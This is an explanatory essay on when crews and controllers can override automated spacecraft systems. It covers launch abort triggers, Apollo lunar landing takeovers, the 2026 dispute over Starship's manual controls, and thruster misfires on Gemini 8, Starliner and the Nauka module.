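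Spaceflight Now (2018) describes the detection of the fault as immediate, but the escape came four to five seconds after the boosters separated. A deliberate delay may partly explain this gap. According to Zak, the system waits six seconds after booster separation before it will start an escape, so that the core can steady itself. Six seconds is slightly longer than the gap, so either one of the figures is approximate or the wait begins before the boosters part. The crew survived the delay, but if the rocket had exploded during it, they would have had no automatic protection.

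### When the abort is the mistake

The designers accepted that delay because normal booster separation is rough enough to look like a failure, and an unnecessary abort is itself dangerous. The Soyuz MS-10 crew experienced about 6.7 times the force of gravity on the way down. In an Apollo abort near the pad, small fins had to unfold at 11 seconds, a cover had to come off at 14.4, the first parachutes had to open at 16 and the main ones at 28. Boeing found that shutting down the engines increased the tension in the structure, so the abort could also break the rocket.

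Shutting down the engines just after liftoff would also have dropped the rocket back onto the launch site. To protect the people and equipment on the ground, the Apollo 8 system blocked engine shutdown from the spacecraft for the first 30 seconds, but a crew escaping during that time would have had to get away from a rocket still under power.

The trigger limits reflect how often each fault would destroy the rocket. Boeing estimated that losing one first-stage engine would destroy it in only 2.3 per cent of cases, excluding engine explosions. An automatic abort for a single lost engine would therefore almost always have taken the crew off a rocket that could have kept flying. Losing two engines would always destroy the rocket, so that was a sensible trigger. An engine's steering mechanism jamming at full deflection carried a similar risk to losing one engine, at 2.4 per cent. The system had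 no trigger for the jam itself and acted only if the rocket began to turn too fast.

A tighter abort limit catches more real failures in time but also causes more false aborts, so it can make a reliable rocket more dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that a rocket fails dangerously once in 100 launches and that a tighter limit triggers an abort in time for a further 2 per cent of those failures, or one launch in 5,000. If one abort in ten kills the crew, the tighter limit saves a crew about once in 5,600 launches. One extra false abort in every 560 launches would kill a crew just as often, cancelling the benefit.

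According to IBM, the main design principle of the Apollo system was that no single failure inside it should cause a false abort or prevent a real one. Three gyroscopes measured the turning rate about each axis, three switches monitored the thrust of each engine, and an automatic abort required two of the three to agree. If each sensor gives a false alarm once in 1,000 flights, independently of the others, at least two will do so together on about three flights in a million. The same calculation applies to sensors that fail to respond. This voting helps much less if one cause, such as strong vibration, affects all three sensors.

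A single gyroscope could turn on the crew's warning light. A false alarm did little harm because the crew needed a second cue before aborting, and NASA warned that the light might blink during normal staging. Designers could therefore make the warning more sensitive than the automatic trigger.

Separate switches let the crew turn off the abort triggers for turning rates and for the loss of two engines. On Apollo 8, if one first-stage engine failed in the first two minutes, the crew was to confirm the loss and then switch off the two-engine trigger. If a second engine failed later, they were to continue the flight. By then it would be clear that the rocket could fly without the first engine, and the turning-rate trigger would still start an abort if the rocket went out of control.

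The crew had to use these switches in advance. Once the system had started an abort, turning off a trigger had no effect, and the escape system needed only 0.20 seconds to react. So the crew could override the automatic abort only by predicting that it would be wrong. If their prediction was wrong, they would have no automatic protection against a failure that might leave no time for a manual abort.

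A wrong setting could also cause an abort. If the automatic system had not armed itself at liftoff, the crew could arm it with a push-button. But if someone pressed the button at the planned moment of liftoff and the engines then shut down on the pad, the system would treat the shutdown as a failure and fire the escape rocket.

### Present-day launchers

Soyuz still relies on automatic triggers. SAE International's *Soyuz MS-10 launch abort prompts investigation into booster anomaly* (2018) lists the main ones as early booster separation, low engine thrust, loss of combustion chamber pressure and loss of guidance. None of these directly measures the fault on MS-10, where a booster separated on time but incorrectly. The system detected the failure because it changed the rocket's direction, much as Apollo's turning-rate trigger would have detected a jammed steering mechanism.

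The computers on Crew Dragon and Orion can start an abort automatically, and the crew and ground controllers can also command one. This is in line with NASA's override rule, which explicitly covers software that starts aborts. A manual command is most useful for a failure that develops slowly or that the sensors were not designed to detect, such as a fire outside the vehicle before launch.

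## Landing on the Moon: Apollo practice and the dispute over Starship's manual controls

A crew in trouble during launch can leave its rocket behind, but a crew landing on the Moon has to abort by stopping the descent and climbing back to orbit. There is usually time for that high above the surface, but lower down the lander may hit the ground before anyone can respond. If the only problem is the landing site, flying on to a better one may be safer than aborting.

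### How the time runs out

On Apollo, a computer in the lunar module steered the descent and controlled the engine using fixed equations, not rules learned from data. According to Draper Laboratory's *Apollo Lunar-Descent Guidance* (1971), the braking phase took the lander from orbit to a point typically 7.8 km from the landing site. The approach phase then brought it to about 30 metres above the site, while the crew watched the ground through the windows.

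The planners wanted the crew to be able to abort at any time until the final decision to land, so they limited how fast the lander could sink at each height. NASA's 1972 report on planning the descents, by Floyd Bennett, gives the response times behind those limits. For an abort using the ascent engine, the planners allowed four seconds of free fall while the crew acted. For an abort using the descent engine after a warning from Earth, they allowed 20 seconds for the communications delay. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds each way, so most of the 20 seconds was presumably for people to notice the problem, agree on it and pass on the warning. Because of this delay, flight controllers only advised the crew.

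The delay matters so much because the lander speeds up as it falls. Suppose the descent engine stops while the lander is sinking at speed v, and the ascent engine starts after a delay d. Lunar gravity g adds to the speed during the delay, and the ascent engine then reduces it at a rate a. The lander stops short of the ground only if the failure happened above the height

H = vd + ½gd² + (v + gd)² / 2a.

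With g at 1.6 metres per second squared and an illustrative 1.5 for a, the lowest safe heights are:

| Delay before the ascent engine starts | Sinking at 1 m/s | Sinking at 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 4 m | 20 m |
| 4 seconds | 35 m | 76 m |
| 8 seconds | 123 m | 197 m |

At 1 metre per second, the lander takes 35 seconds to cover the last 35 metres. A crew that needs 4 seconds to respond cannot escape an engine failure at any point during that time. An automatic abort within 1 second would shorten that period to about 4 seconds. If the engine stops at 10 metres, the lander hits the ground about 3 seconds later, at nearly 6 metres per second.

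Apollo crews also had time to prevent one kind of error that might have developed too fast for them to correct later. During braking, the computer used its own estimate of height until the landing radar supplied a measurement. If the lander was much higher than estimated, correcting the estimate would make the computer steer down steeply, perhaps too fast for the ascent engine to stop the fall in an abort. The crew and controllers therefore compared the two heights before letting the computer use the radar data. If the difference was over the limit, they were to withhold the data from the computer and abort. On Apollo 11, the radar gave good data for 54 seconds before the crew enabled the updates.

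### What the Apollo commanders took over

Apollo 11 landed in July 1969 with Neil Armstrong at the controls. An initial navigation error had put the lander about 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) off target, and the computer was guiding it into rough ground around West Crater. Bennett's table of events gives these times:

| Time after engine ignition | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 min 17 s and 5 min 57 s | The computer gives two program alarms |
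| 8 min 27 s | The approach phase begins |
| 9 min 13 s to 9 min 53 s | Three more alarms |
| 10 min 17 s | Armstrong takes manual control at 410 feet (125 m) |
| 11 min 23 s | The low-propellant light comes on |
| 12 min 35 s | The lander touches down |

The alarms meant the computer was overloaded. It kept guiding the lander, but the alarms stopped Armstrong from concentrating on the view until late in the descent. Three of the five alarms came during the 110 seconds between the start of the approach and his takeover, when he most needed to look outside.

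Armstrong's flight below 410 feet took 52 to 62 seconds longer than NASA had predicted for an automatic landing. He therefore took control roughly 80 seconds before the computer would have landed. If the ground ahead was too rough, the time to harm was those 80 seconds, far longer than an engine failure at that height would have left him. Nobody knows whether the automatic landing would have failed. The display that predicted the landing point first indicated a spot short of the crater and later the rocks beyond it.

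Manual control still relied on the computer. Armstrong tilted the lander with a hand controller to move it over the surface, and the computer fired the thrusters to hold the tilt. He set the rate of descent with a switch, and the computer adjusted the engine to match. He could steer away from a bad landing site this way, but not if the computer failed. For that case, the lander had a separate abort guidance system, one of the main systems that *Human Lunar Landing Experience On Project Apollo* (Eppler, 2019) covers.

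Armstrong landed about 1,100 feet (335 m) beyond the automatic landing point and 400 feet (120 m) to one side. He had 40 to 50 seconds of propellant left and would have had to land or abort within 20 to 30 seconds. By these figures, the extra flying used more than half the propellant margin that an automatic landing would have left. A takeover during landing therefore has a second time limit, because the pilot has to find a safe spot before the propellant runs low.

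Crews could also correct the computer without taking over. During the approach, the commander could move the landing target with the hand controller, and the computer would steer to the new point. On Apollo 12, in November 1969, Pete Conrad moved the target several times, by up to 436 feet (133 m). On Apollo 11, the only such input was accidental.

Conrad also took manual control, although the guidance was working very well. He wanted to land closer to Surveyor III, an uncrewed probe on the surface, and touched down about 420 feet (130 m) short of the automatic landing point. Dust hid much of the ground in the final moments. NASA responded by adding automation for later commanders, who could have the computer cancel any sideways drift while they controlled the rate of descent.

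Every Apollo commander who landed on the Moon used manual control. *The Mars Tax*, in The Space Review, cites this fact from NASA's auditors to argue that such controls are essential. The record supports that argument less than it seems to, because not every manual landing was a rescue. Apollo 12's commander took over for convenience, and Apollo 11's did so to avoid ground that might have been dangerous. But Apollo's computer had no sensor for detecting boulders, so the commander's eyes were the only protection against them.

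### The audit of March 2026

NASA plans its next crewed landing for 2028, using a commercial lander. SpaceX is building a 171-foot-tall (52 m) version of Starship, and Blue Origin is building the 53-foot-tall (16 m) Blue Moon Mark 2. On 10 March 2026 NASA's Inspector General, who audits the agency independently, published report IG-26-004 on both landers.

The auditors found that NASA and SpaceX disagree on whether Starship meets the requirement for manual control, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026). They added that NASA's tracking of the risk "indicates a worsening trend". They describe the requirement as covering every phase of flight, which is slightly broader than NASA's rules, which make an exception when switching to manual control would be dangerous.

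At the critical design review, NASA and SpaceX settle the detailed design before building the flight vehicle. The auditors warned that if they have no concrete solution by then, the design may "lock in automation as the only available landing method". Changing it later would be expensive. The auditors judged that this makes SpaceX more likely to ask for a waiver, a formal exemption from the requirement, to protect its schedule.

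SpaceX has had such a waiver before, for the Crew Dragon capsule that takes astronauts to the International Space Station. The Silicon Graybeard's *NASA doesn't like SpaceX HLS Manual Controls* (2026) quotes an account of that dispute. SpaceX wanted touchscreens with only a few flight commands for the crew, while NASA wanted something close to joysticks. Garrett Reisman, a former astronaut then working at SpaceX, helped arrange a compromise that lets the crew fly by touchscreen. The crew therefore still had manual control under the waiver, which presumably covered the parts of the requirement that touchscreen control did not meet.

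NASA could accept the exemption partly because a cargo version of Dragon had been flying to the station for years. Those flights tested much of the automation in the place where crews would later depend on it. However, the original cargo Dragon did not test automated docking, because it stopped near the station and a robotic arm caught it.

Starship will have much less evidence of this kind. The auditors noted that it won't have "the same level of proven flight heritage" in the environment where crews will use it. NASA requires one uncrewed landing on the Moon first, but a lander that failed half the time would have an even chance of passing. According to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* (2026), NASA's threshold for losing a crew during lunar operations is about 1 in 40. SpaceX would need about 120 successful landings in a row to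 show with 95 per cent confidence, from landings alone, that failures were rarer than this. No lander programme could do that before carrying people, so NASA has to rely on simulations, component tests and Starship's flights near Earth. These are unlikely to reveal every fault that a real lunar landing would.

The landing area also leaves less room for error than Apollo's did. Slopes near the lunar south pole reach 20 degrees, but NASA wants the landers to tilt by no more than 8 degrees after touchdown. The auditors worry that Starship's momentum could tip it over. Manual steering may be of little use once a lander that tall starts to topple. A pilot can help more by rejecting a bad site while the lander still has the height and propellant to reach another.

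Blue Origin had not yet made its key decisions on manual control when the audit appeared, so it had no comparable dispute with NASA but also no agreed solution.

### The case for SpaceX's approach

SpaceX has said little in public about the lander's controls, so outsiders have to infer much of its case. It has promised to meet the requirement, which suggests that the disagreement is about how much control is enough. Part of the dispute may be whether the crew could do more than choose another landing site. Conrad's changes of target were an effective override, but NASA's current piloting rule requires more than choosing among the guidance system's options.

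Crew Dragon's record supports SpaceX's position. Tribou, in *NASA audit raises concerns about astronaut safety*, notes that Crew Dragon has made all its dockings with the station autonomously. NASA granted one exemption and got a reliable vehicle, so SpaceX can reasonably argue that good automation deserves credit. But a docking capsule can usually stop or back away if something looks wrong, while a lander near the surface has to keep its engines running to stay up and can't hover for long.

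The strongest argument from Apollo may also be weaker now. Apollo commanders had to look for boulders and craters because their computer couldn't. A modern lander can carry sensors that map hazards during the descent. SpaceX's crew will sit at the top of the vehicle, above an elevator door about 115 feet (35 m) up, so they may see the ground beneath them mainly through cameras, and software can use the same images.

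However, automatic landings near the south pole have a poor record so far. Tribou points out that both of Intuitive Machines' uncrewed landers tipped over after touchdown there. These failures show that an automated lander can reach the surface in this terrain and still tip over, but they are weak evidence about Starship's reliability because both craft were small and relatively cheap. A pilot might not have saved them.

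According to New Space Economy's summary of the audit, NASA has given the companies, including SpaceX, technical help with hazard detection and manual control design, among other subjects. The summary also reports that Starship meets the 1-in-40 threshold according to current estimates. Those estimates depend on assumptions about software faults that nobody has yet been able to check in a lunar landing.

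### Developments since the audit

NASA agreed to study the Crew Dragon waiver for lessons that might apply to the landers, as the auditors had recommended. In May 2026, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA's Return to the Moon* again reported that NASA and SpaceX disagreed on whether the crew could override the automation during descent.

The audit had listed Starship's critical design review for August 2026. In July GAO, the auditing arm of the US Congress, said SpaceX was more than a year behind its original schedule for that review and for the uncrewed landing. Blue Origin planned its own critical design review for December. NASA was considering simpler mission designs from both companies and intended to choose whichever lander was ready.

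Neither NASA nor SpaceX appears to have announced the result of the August review, or even whether it took place. In an October presentation, *NASA's Human Landing System*, Creech, who manages NASA's lander programme, left open which lander would make the first landing in early 2028. The presentation did not mention manual control. It listed a critical design review among Blue Origin's coming milestones but not among SpaceX's, which is weak evidence that SpaceX has held its review.

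The same month, NASA's independent safety panel urged a review of the mission architecture because of the refuelling that the landers need, as reported in SatNews' *NASA Safety Panel Urges Architecture Review Over Lunar Lander Refueling Demands* (2026). The panel's earlier 2025 report is more relevant to the dispute over controls. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*, it criticised NASA's early use of fixed-price contracts for new crewed vehicles, saying they had blurred responsibilities and made it harder for NASA to keep enough technical oversight. Under such a contract, a dispute over what a requirement means can also become a dispute over who pays for the change.

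Manual controls are of little use to a crew that hasn't practised with them. Payload's *US Moon Landers Face Risks from Fire, Mass and Prop Transfer* reported in 2025 that NASA feared SpaceX's training facilities would be inadequate for teaching astronauts to fly Starship by hand in an emergency. China's astronauts already train in a simulator of their Lanyue lander that lets them override the automatic touchdown, according to jatan.space's *Moon Monday Issue 276*. SpaceX and NASA have not publicly shown a comparable Starship simulator.

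Artemis III, a 2027 test flight in Earth orbit, will give astronauts some experience with the new vehicles. According to jatan.space, the crew will enter the Blue Moon prototype but not the Starship prototype, which will have no life support. If that plan holds, the first people to ride in the lunar Starship may already be on their way to a Moon landing.

### What simulator pilots add to the argument

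Nobody has taken over a lunar landing from a computer since 1972, so recent evidence comes from simulators. In *Pilot Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness During Lunar Landing Mode Transitions*, Hainley, Duda and colleagues (2013) tested 13 people in a stationary simulator of Altair, a lander from NASA's earlier Constellation programme. After training, each person flew 24 approaches, for a total of 312. Each approach changed from full autopilot to one of three manual modes, and half also included a change of landing point.

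The hand controller worked much as it had on Apollo. The pilot used it to set how fast the lander turned, and the lander held its attitude when the pilot let go. A display called a flight director showed the pilot how to steer. The researchers wanted a "graceful" change of control, with no unsafe loss of flying accuracy and no unacceptable change in workload or situation awareness (the pilot's knowledge of what the vehicle is doing). They considered all three because a pilot can keep the tracking error (the gap between the steering cue and the lander's actual motion) small by staring at the cue and neglecting the fuel gauge.

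Johnson, Duda and colleagues (2017) built a computer model to explain how attention, workload and awareness changed in a simulated landing of this kind. The model treats attention as a limited resource. When pilots start to steer by hand, they have less attention for instruments that are not urgent, and their knowledge of what those instruments show becomes less certain. Workload can therefore rise and awareness fall even while the pilot is steering well. During Apollo 11, alarms similarly drew attention away from the window before the takeover began.

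These experiments are better evidence about a planned change of control than about an emergency. The pilots had trained for the change, and the flight director still showed them good guidance. In a real takeover the guidance itself may have failed, and a pilot who followed its cue would repeat the computer's mistake. A simulator that doesn't move also leaves out the sensations of landing, including the effects of recent weightlessness on a pilot's balance.

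Pilots may find it harder to notice that the guidance is wrong than to fly without it. In other simulator trials, pilots landed by hand within a metre of the centre of the site, whether or not their displays included images of the terrain. But when the navigation failed without warning, they were better at spotting the failure if they had a live sensor view of the ground. For a tall lander with a poor direct view of the ground, such a display could matter as much as the hand controller.

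The least favourable result for pilots comes from *Examination of Human Performance during Lunar Landing* (Chua, Feigh and Braun, 2010), which extrapolated from experimental data to compare human pilots with an automated landing system. The pilots did as well as the automation or better in only 18 per cent of the relevant cases, and they needed more fuel. This is a good reason not to fly every landing by hand. It is much weaker evidence against a manual backup for when the automation fails, because the study compared pilots with automation that was working.

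The earlier test of a manual mode quantifies the difference. The crew must prevent more accidents (p × s) than the mode causes (q). Leaving aside faults in the controls, q is roughly f × m, where f is how often pilots take over unnecessarily and m is the chance that an unnecessary takeover ends in an accident.

Suppose, for illustration, that pilots prevent 80 per cent of the accidents and that one unnecessary takeover in 100 causes an accident. If pilots take over from working automation on every landing, manual control makes landing safer only if the automation would fail more than once in 80 landings. If they take over from working automation on one landing in ten, that threshold falls to once in 800. Better training and displays that help a crew recognise a good automatic landing therefore strengthen the case for having manual controls.

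SpaceX could in principle make Starship's automation reliable enough to meet either limit. Demonstrating this through flights would take about 240 flawless landings for the first limit and about 2,400 for the second, but NASA will probably have seen only one before the first crewed landing.

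## Thrusters fired wrongly: Gemini 8, Starliner in 2019 and the Nauka module

A spacecraft in orbit can coast with every thruster off, unlike a lander close to the Moon's surface, so the simplest override for a thruster that fires by mistake is to cut its power or propellant. The crew of Gemini 8 could do this in March 1966 but took almost 18 minutes, because they first suspected the vehicle they had docked with. Boeing's Starliner capsule had nobody on board when it fired its thrusters wrongly in December 2019, and commands from the ground reached it late. In July 2021 the crew of the International Space Station could see the thrusters of the new Nauka module firing but had no way to stop them.

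None of these faults involved AI. A short circuit caused the first, and conventional software caused the other two.

### Gemini 8 and the wrong suspect

Neil Armstrong and David Scott docked their Gemini capsule with the Agena, an uncrewed target vehicle, about six and a half hours after liftoff. It was the first docking in space. Each vehicle had its own thrusters and attitude control, so either could turn the joined pair.

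Twenty-seven minutes later, Gemini's thruster 8 began to fire. The capsule's wiring kept a voltage on one end of each thruster valve's coil, and the control system fired the thruster by connecting the other end to ground. A short circuit to ground therefore had the same effect as a command to fire. The fullest timeline is in NASA's *Gemini Program Mission Report Gemini VIII* (1966):

| Time since the fault began | Event |
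|---|---|
| 0 | Thruster 8 fires for 4.9 seconds, pauses for 4 seconds, then fires continuously |
| 11 s | The crew turns on Gemini's attitude control to resist the rotation |
| 2 min 11 s | Thruster 8 stops by itself |
| 6 min 54 s | Thruster 8 starts again |
| 12 min 12 s | By now the crew seriously suspects its own spacecraft |
| 14 min 46 s | The crew undocks from the Agena |
| 15 min 58 s | The crew activates the separate re-entry thrusters, which do not respond |
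| 17 min 49 s | The crew opens the circuit breakers and thruster 8 stops |
| 18 min 37 s | The re-entry thrusters begin to slow the spin |
| 25 min 3 s | The spacecraft is steady |

Scott noticed the problem within seconds, when his instruments showed a roll of 5 degrees per second and a tilt of about 30 degrees. Neither man had felt the motion or heard the thruster, although both had their helmets off. It was dark outside, and the spacecraft had just left the range of a tracking station, so mission control could not help. Contact resumed just after the undocking.

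The crew had good reason to blame the Agena. As AmericaSpace's *‘Serious Problems Here’* (2021) points out, Gemini's own thrusters were switched off. Scott had also just sent the Agena a command to start a recorder, so the timing suggested a fault there. But the switch for Gemini's thrusters turned off only the control electronics and left the voltage on the valves.

The crew's first actions produced misleading evidence. Scott turned off the Agena's attitude control, and neither he nor Armstrong noticed a change. Flight controllers later concluded from the recorded data that the Agena had been resisting the rotation and that turning off its attitude control had made the vehicles rotate faster. Armstrong could steady the vehicles with Gemini's thrusters, but the rotation returned when he released the hand controller. No cockpit display showed which thrusters were firing.

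Then thruster 8 stopped, and the vehicles stayed almost still for nearly five minutes. An intermittent fault is hard to diagnose because it can stop just after an unrelated action. The pause was the safest time to cut all power to Gemini's thrusters. The crew tried to troubleshoot with the system completely off only after the rotation had returned, and they gave up because the vehicles were turning too fast.

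They also closed the valves that fed propellant to the thrusters, then reopened them when nothing seemed to change. Propellant left in the lines may have kept the thruster firing for a while, in which case the crew had found a working override and abandoned it too soon.

According to a later NASA account, Armstrong noticed that the propellant for Gemini's orbital thrusters had fallen below 30 per cent, which suggested that the fault was in Gemini and that one of these thrusters was firing. But the crew had already been using them to fight the rotation, so the low reading was weak evidence by itself.

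### How undocking shortened the time to harm

Undocking showed that the fault was in the capsule, but it also made the fault more dangerous because, without the Agena's mass, the same thruster turned the capsule much faster. The roll rate went from 5 to 30 degrees per second in 17 seconds and reached about 300 degrees per second, nearly one full turn every second. While thruster 8 was firing alone, the roll rate increased by an average of about 2 degrees per second every second.

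Smithsonian Magazine describes the crew as in danger of losing consciousness, but according to evidence from 1966, they felt the onset of vertigo without nausea or pain. NASA calculated that the spin exposed them to less than twice the force of gravity. This force grows with the square of the roll rate, so if the thruster had kept firing, it would have doubled after about another minute and quadrupled after two and a half. Nobody knows when the men would have passed out, but it would probably have been within minutes.

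The crew might have lost the ability to act before they lost consciousness. The circuit breakers were overhead, and leaning forward and twisting to see them brought on disorientation. The men found they could read the panel if they kept their heads against the headrests and turned only slightly. The time they had to act therefore depended on how long they could still find the right breakers, as well as on how much force they could endure.

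The re-entry thrusters did not fire at first because part of the control electronics had no power. The crew did not remember switching it off. They regained control by selecting a mode that bypassed those electronics. NASA now considers this kind of independent path the most robust form of manual control. Stopping the misfiring thruster had kept the spin from getting faster, but the crew needed more than six more minutes to stop the spin.

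When the Gemini 8 crew began to seriously suspect their own spacecraft, about two-thirds of the time before thruster 8 finally stopped had already passed. They had that much time only because the Agena's mass slowed the rotation. A capsule on its own, with its spin increasing by 2 degrees per second every second, would reach 300 degrees per second in two and a half minutes, although its crew would have no other vehicle to suspect.

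Gemini 8's orbital thrusters used 190 pounds (86 kg) of propellant during the emergency, more than a quarter of the usable supply. About 32 of the 72 pounds loaded for the re-entry thrusters remained, so the crew had used about 56 per cent. NASA's later summary gives 75 per cent, which does not match the 1966 figures. Either amount was enough to end the flight under the mission rules. The planned three-day mission lasted less than 11 hours, and Scott did not get to do his spacewalk.

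From Gemini 9 onwards, NASA fitted the spacecraft with a single switch that could cut power to all the orbital thrusters before a rotation built up. It also recommended that crews facing an unexplained rotation cut all power to the control system before looking for the cause, if circumstances permitted.

If the Agena had been at fault, switching off Gemini's thrusters would have left the crew unable to counteract the Agena's, but they could have switched their own back on within seconds. A quick, reversible action that also tests a diagnosis is usually worth trying early. Undocking was harder to reverse, and it removed the mass that had been slowing the buildup of the spin and giving the crew time to respond.

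### Starliner's clock

Starliner lifted off on 20 December 2019 for an uncrewed test flight to the space station. The capsule was supposed to read the time from its Atlas V rocket during the final countdown. NASA found that it did so before the rocket had set the correct time for liftoff. According to *Boeing's 2nd Starliner software glitch could have led to an in-space collision*, this happened nearly 11 hours before liftoff.

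After separating from the rocket, the capsule followed the instructions for a different stage of the mission. SpaceNews reported that it missed the engine burn that should have put it into orbit 31 minutes after liftoff. It also used too much propellant. The computers were still running, and each command matched the time on the capsule's clock.

Controllers on the ground had two deadlines for correcting this fault. The first was the point at which the capsule would no longer have enough propellant to reach the station. The second concerned safety, because a capsule that has not reached orbit comes back down before it has circled the Earth once. Controllers noticed the missed burn, but problems with the radio link delayed their commands. They got the capsule into a stable orbit before the second deadline, but GeekWire reported that by the time engineers had corrected the problem, it was too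 late to reach the station. Starliner landed in New Mexico two days after launch.

NASA said that astronauts on board could have stepped in. This is plausible, mainly because they would not have needed the radio link. Starliner separated from its rocket about 15 minutes after liftoff, so a crew would have had about 16 minutes before the planned burn. They would have needed only a wristwatch to see that a clock was wrong by 11 hours, and the frequent thruster firings would have been another cue.

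But the flight did not test this claim. If the crew had missed those cues, they would have had to notice that a burn had failed to start, which is easy to miss. They would then have had to stop the unnecessary firings and point the capsule correctly, and their manual commands would have had to work despite the wrong clock. NASA was also preparing to put astronauts on Starliner, so it had an interest in showing that they would have been safe. A crew would still probably have had enough time to save the visit to the station.

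The fault could also have returned later in the flight. NASASpaceflight (2019) reported that a Boeing representative said on launch day that much work remained to make sure the timer problem would not recur during entry and landing. According to Aerospace America, a Boeing official later acknowledged that more complete testing could have found the clock error before the flight.

### A fault that people had to catch beforehand

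The clock error led Boeing and NASA to check the software for other phases of the flight. Hours before the planned landing, they found and corrected a second error, which affected the service module, the section behind the capsule that carries most of Starliner's thrusters and propellant. Starliner discards this module before re-entry, and the module then fires its thrusters to move clear.

Boeing called the problem a valve mapping error. The software matched its commands to the wrong thruster valves for this manoeuvre, so it would have fired the wrong thrusters. *Boeing's Starliner test flight had a 2nd critical software issue* reported that Paul Hill, a member of NASA's safety panel, warned of uncontrolled motion and "the potential for a catastrophic spacecraft failure". Boeing accepted that the thrusters would have fired wrongly but told The Space Review and other outlets that the consequences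 were unclear. The service module could have hit the capsule and damaged the heat shield, which is on the side facing the service module, just before the capsule needed it.

Once the modules had separated, a crew would have had very little time. If the service module moves away at speed v and its thrusters push it back with acceleration a, it returns to the capsule after

t = 2v / a.

For illustration, if Starliner's service module left the capsule at 0.5 metres per second and the wrong thrusters pushed it back at 0.1 metres per second squared, it would stop 1.25 metres away. It would then hit the capsule at 0.5 metres per second, 10 seconds after separation. At half that acceleration, it would hit after 20 seconds.

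The illustrative crew from the docking example, with a median response of 30 seconds and a spread of 0.5, would respond too late 99 per cent of the time in the first case and 79 per cent in the second. These figures don't include the time the capsule needs to move clear. The crew would also have had poor cues, because the heat shield blocks the view of the service module and some jolting is normal at separation.

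Even a crew that noticed at once probably could not have stopped the service module's thrusters. After separation, the module follows its own stored sequence, so the crew could only have tried to dodge it with the capsule's small re-entry thrusters. A warning before separation would have been far more useful, because the crew could have delayed the separation while engineers looked for the cause.

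The engineers managed that partly by luck. They were looking for further errors because the clock had failed, and if it had worked, they might have had no reason to recheck the separation software during the flight. The patch is good evidence that ground teams can remove a fault when they have hours to do it, but much weaker evidence that they will know to look for one.

### Nauka turns the space station

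Nauka, a Russian laboratory module, docked with the space station at 9:29 a.m. US Eastern time on 29 July 2021. About three hours later, as two cosmonauts were preparing to open the hatch to the module, its thrusters began to fire and the station started to turn.

| Time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:34 p.m. | The station begins to drift out of its normal attitude |
| 12:42 p.m. | Mission control declares a loss of attitude control |
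| 1:29 p.m. | Controllers regain attitude control |

The first two times come from Astronomy's *International Space Station saved from out-of-control spin* and the third from Gizmodo. NASA (2021) reports that flight controllers noticed the firing at 12:45. The earlier time of 12:42 fits better with DW's *Russia blames ISS incident on software glitch* (2021), which reports that the station was out of position for 47 minutes.

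Vladimir Solovyov, the flight director for the Russian part of the station, said that a brief software failure had caused Nauka to mistakenly carry out a command to fire its engines and withdraw. The engines were therefore pushing Nauka away from the station while it was firmly attached.

The crew saw the thrusters firing and told the ground, but they could not switch them off because the station did not yet have a working command link to Nauka. For its first hours docked to the station, the module was still controlled by its own computer. It reportedly accepted direct commands only from ground stations in Russia, and the space station was out of their range. Solovyov said after the incident that engineers had created a reliable command interface and connected Nauka to the station's power.

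The remaining way to override Nauka's thrusters was to fire other thrusters against them. The station normally holds its attitude with large spinning wheels, but these are too weak to resist thrusters for long. Mission control in Houston therefore handed attitude control to Moscow, which fired the thrusters of the Zvezda service module and then those of a docked Progress cargo ship.

Accounts disagree on how the firing ended. Gizmodo reports that Russian controllers switched off Nauka's thrusters, while The Weather Network's *Space Station tumbled end-over-end due to Russian module thruster glitch* says there was no apparent way to shut them down. Both could be true if a command got through only later, but the thrusters may also have run out of usable propellant. This matters because opposing thrusters can counter the firing only while they have enough force and propellant. If the faulty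 thrusters stop only when their tank is empty, the size of that tank determines how long people have to counter them.

Early reports also understated the motion. NASA first said that the station had tilted by about 45 degrees and that the crew was never in any danger, according to *Russia's Nauka module briefly tilts space station with unplanned thruster fire*. EarthSky's *The Nauka module mishap that sent ISS tumbling*, citing a NASA official, later reported that the station had turned about one and a half times, or 540 degrees.

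Even that rotation averaged only about 0.2 degrees per second over the 47 minutes, roughly 1,500 times slower than Gemini 8's fastest roll. The crew were not at risk of blacking out, so the most likely harm was to the station's structure. An outside expert quoted in BGR's *Russia Blames Frightening ISS Nauka Incident On A Software Error* thought the station had probably not come close to structural damage, but warned against tumbling a 400-tonne station with large, flexible solar arrays. Controllers also had to worry about power and communications, because a turning station can't keep its solar panels and antennas pointed correctly.

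The time to harm was therefore probably longer than the 47 minutes controllers needed, but nobody has published a precise figure. The 400-tonne station suffered little damage in the eight minutes between the first drift and the declaration. On the undocked Gemini capsule, thruster 8 produced a dangerous spin in only about three minutes.

The recovery used propellant on the station, and NASA postponed Starliner's second uncrewed test flight, planned for the next day. If the thrusters had threatened the structure, the crew's last resort would have been to leave in the docked Soyuz and Crew Dragon capsules. Undocking from a rotating station would have been more dangerous than a normal departure, so they would have had to leave before the spin became severe.

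### Wrong outputs and silent failures

In the Starliner and Nauka incidents, the software kept running and gave the wrong commands. Lorraine Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, found in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* that this is the usual pattern in recorded accidents and near misses. Two teams working for the NASA Engineering and Safety Center spent two years collecting the incidents, which *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace* (Prokop, 2023) describes in detail.

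The sample consists of 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023. Spacecraft account for 31 and launch vehicles for 8. The rest involved aircraft, missiles, medical equipment and commercial systems. In 47 incidents, or 85 per cent, the software produced a wrong or unexpected output. In the other 8 it failed silently, meaning it stopped or responded far too slowly.

Silent failures are easier to detect than wrong commands because a simple device can detect a missing signal. A watchdog timer raises an alarm or forces a restart if a regular signal from the computer doesn't arrive. It works without any information about what the computer should be doing. But a computer that sends wrong commands can still send that signal on time, so the watchdog doesn't react. To detect a wrong command, a person or a second system must compare it with the correct one, or detect that the vehicle is not moving as it should.

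This lengthens the delay before the first cue and makes the diagnosis harder. Starliner's software fired thrusters it was allowed to fire, but at the wrong time. Gemini 8's fault was electrical, so it is not on Prokop's list, but it caused the same difficulty. The crew could see that the vehicles were turning but not which thruster was responsible.

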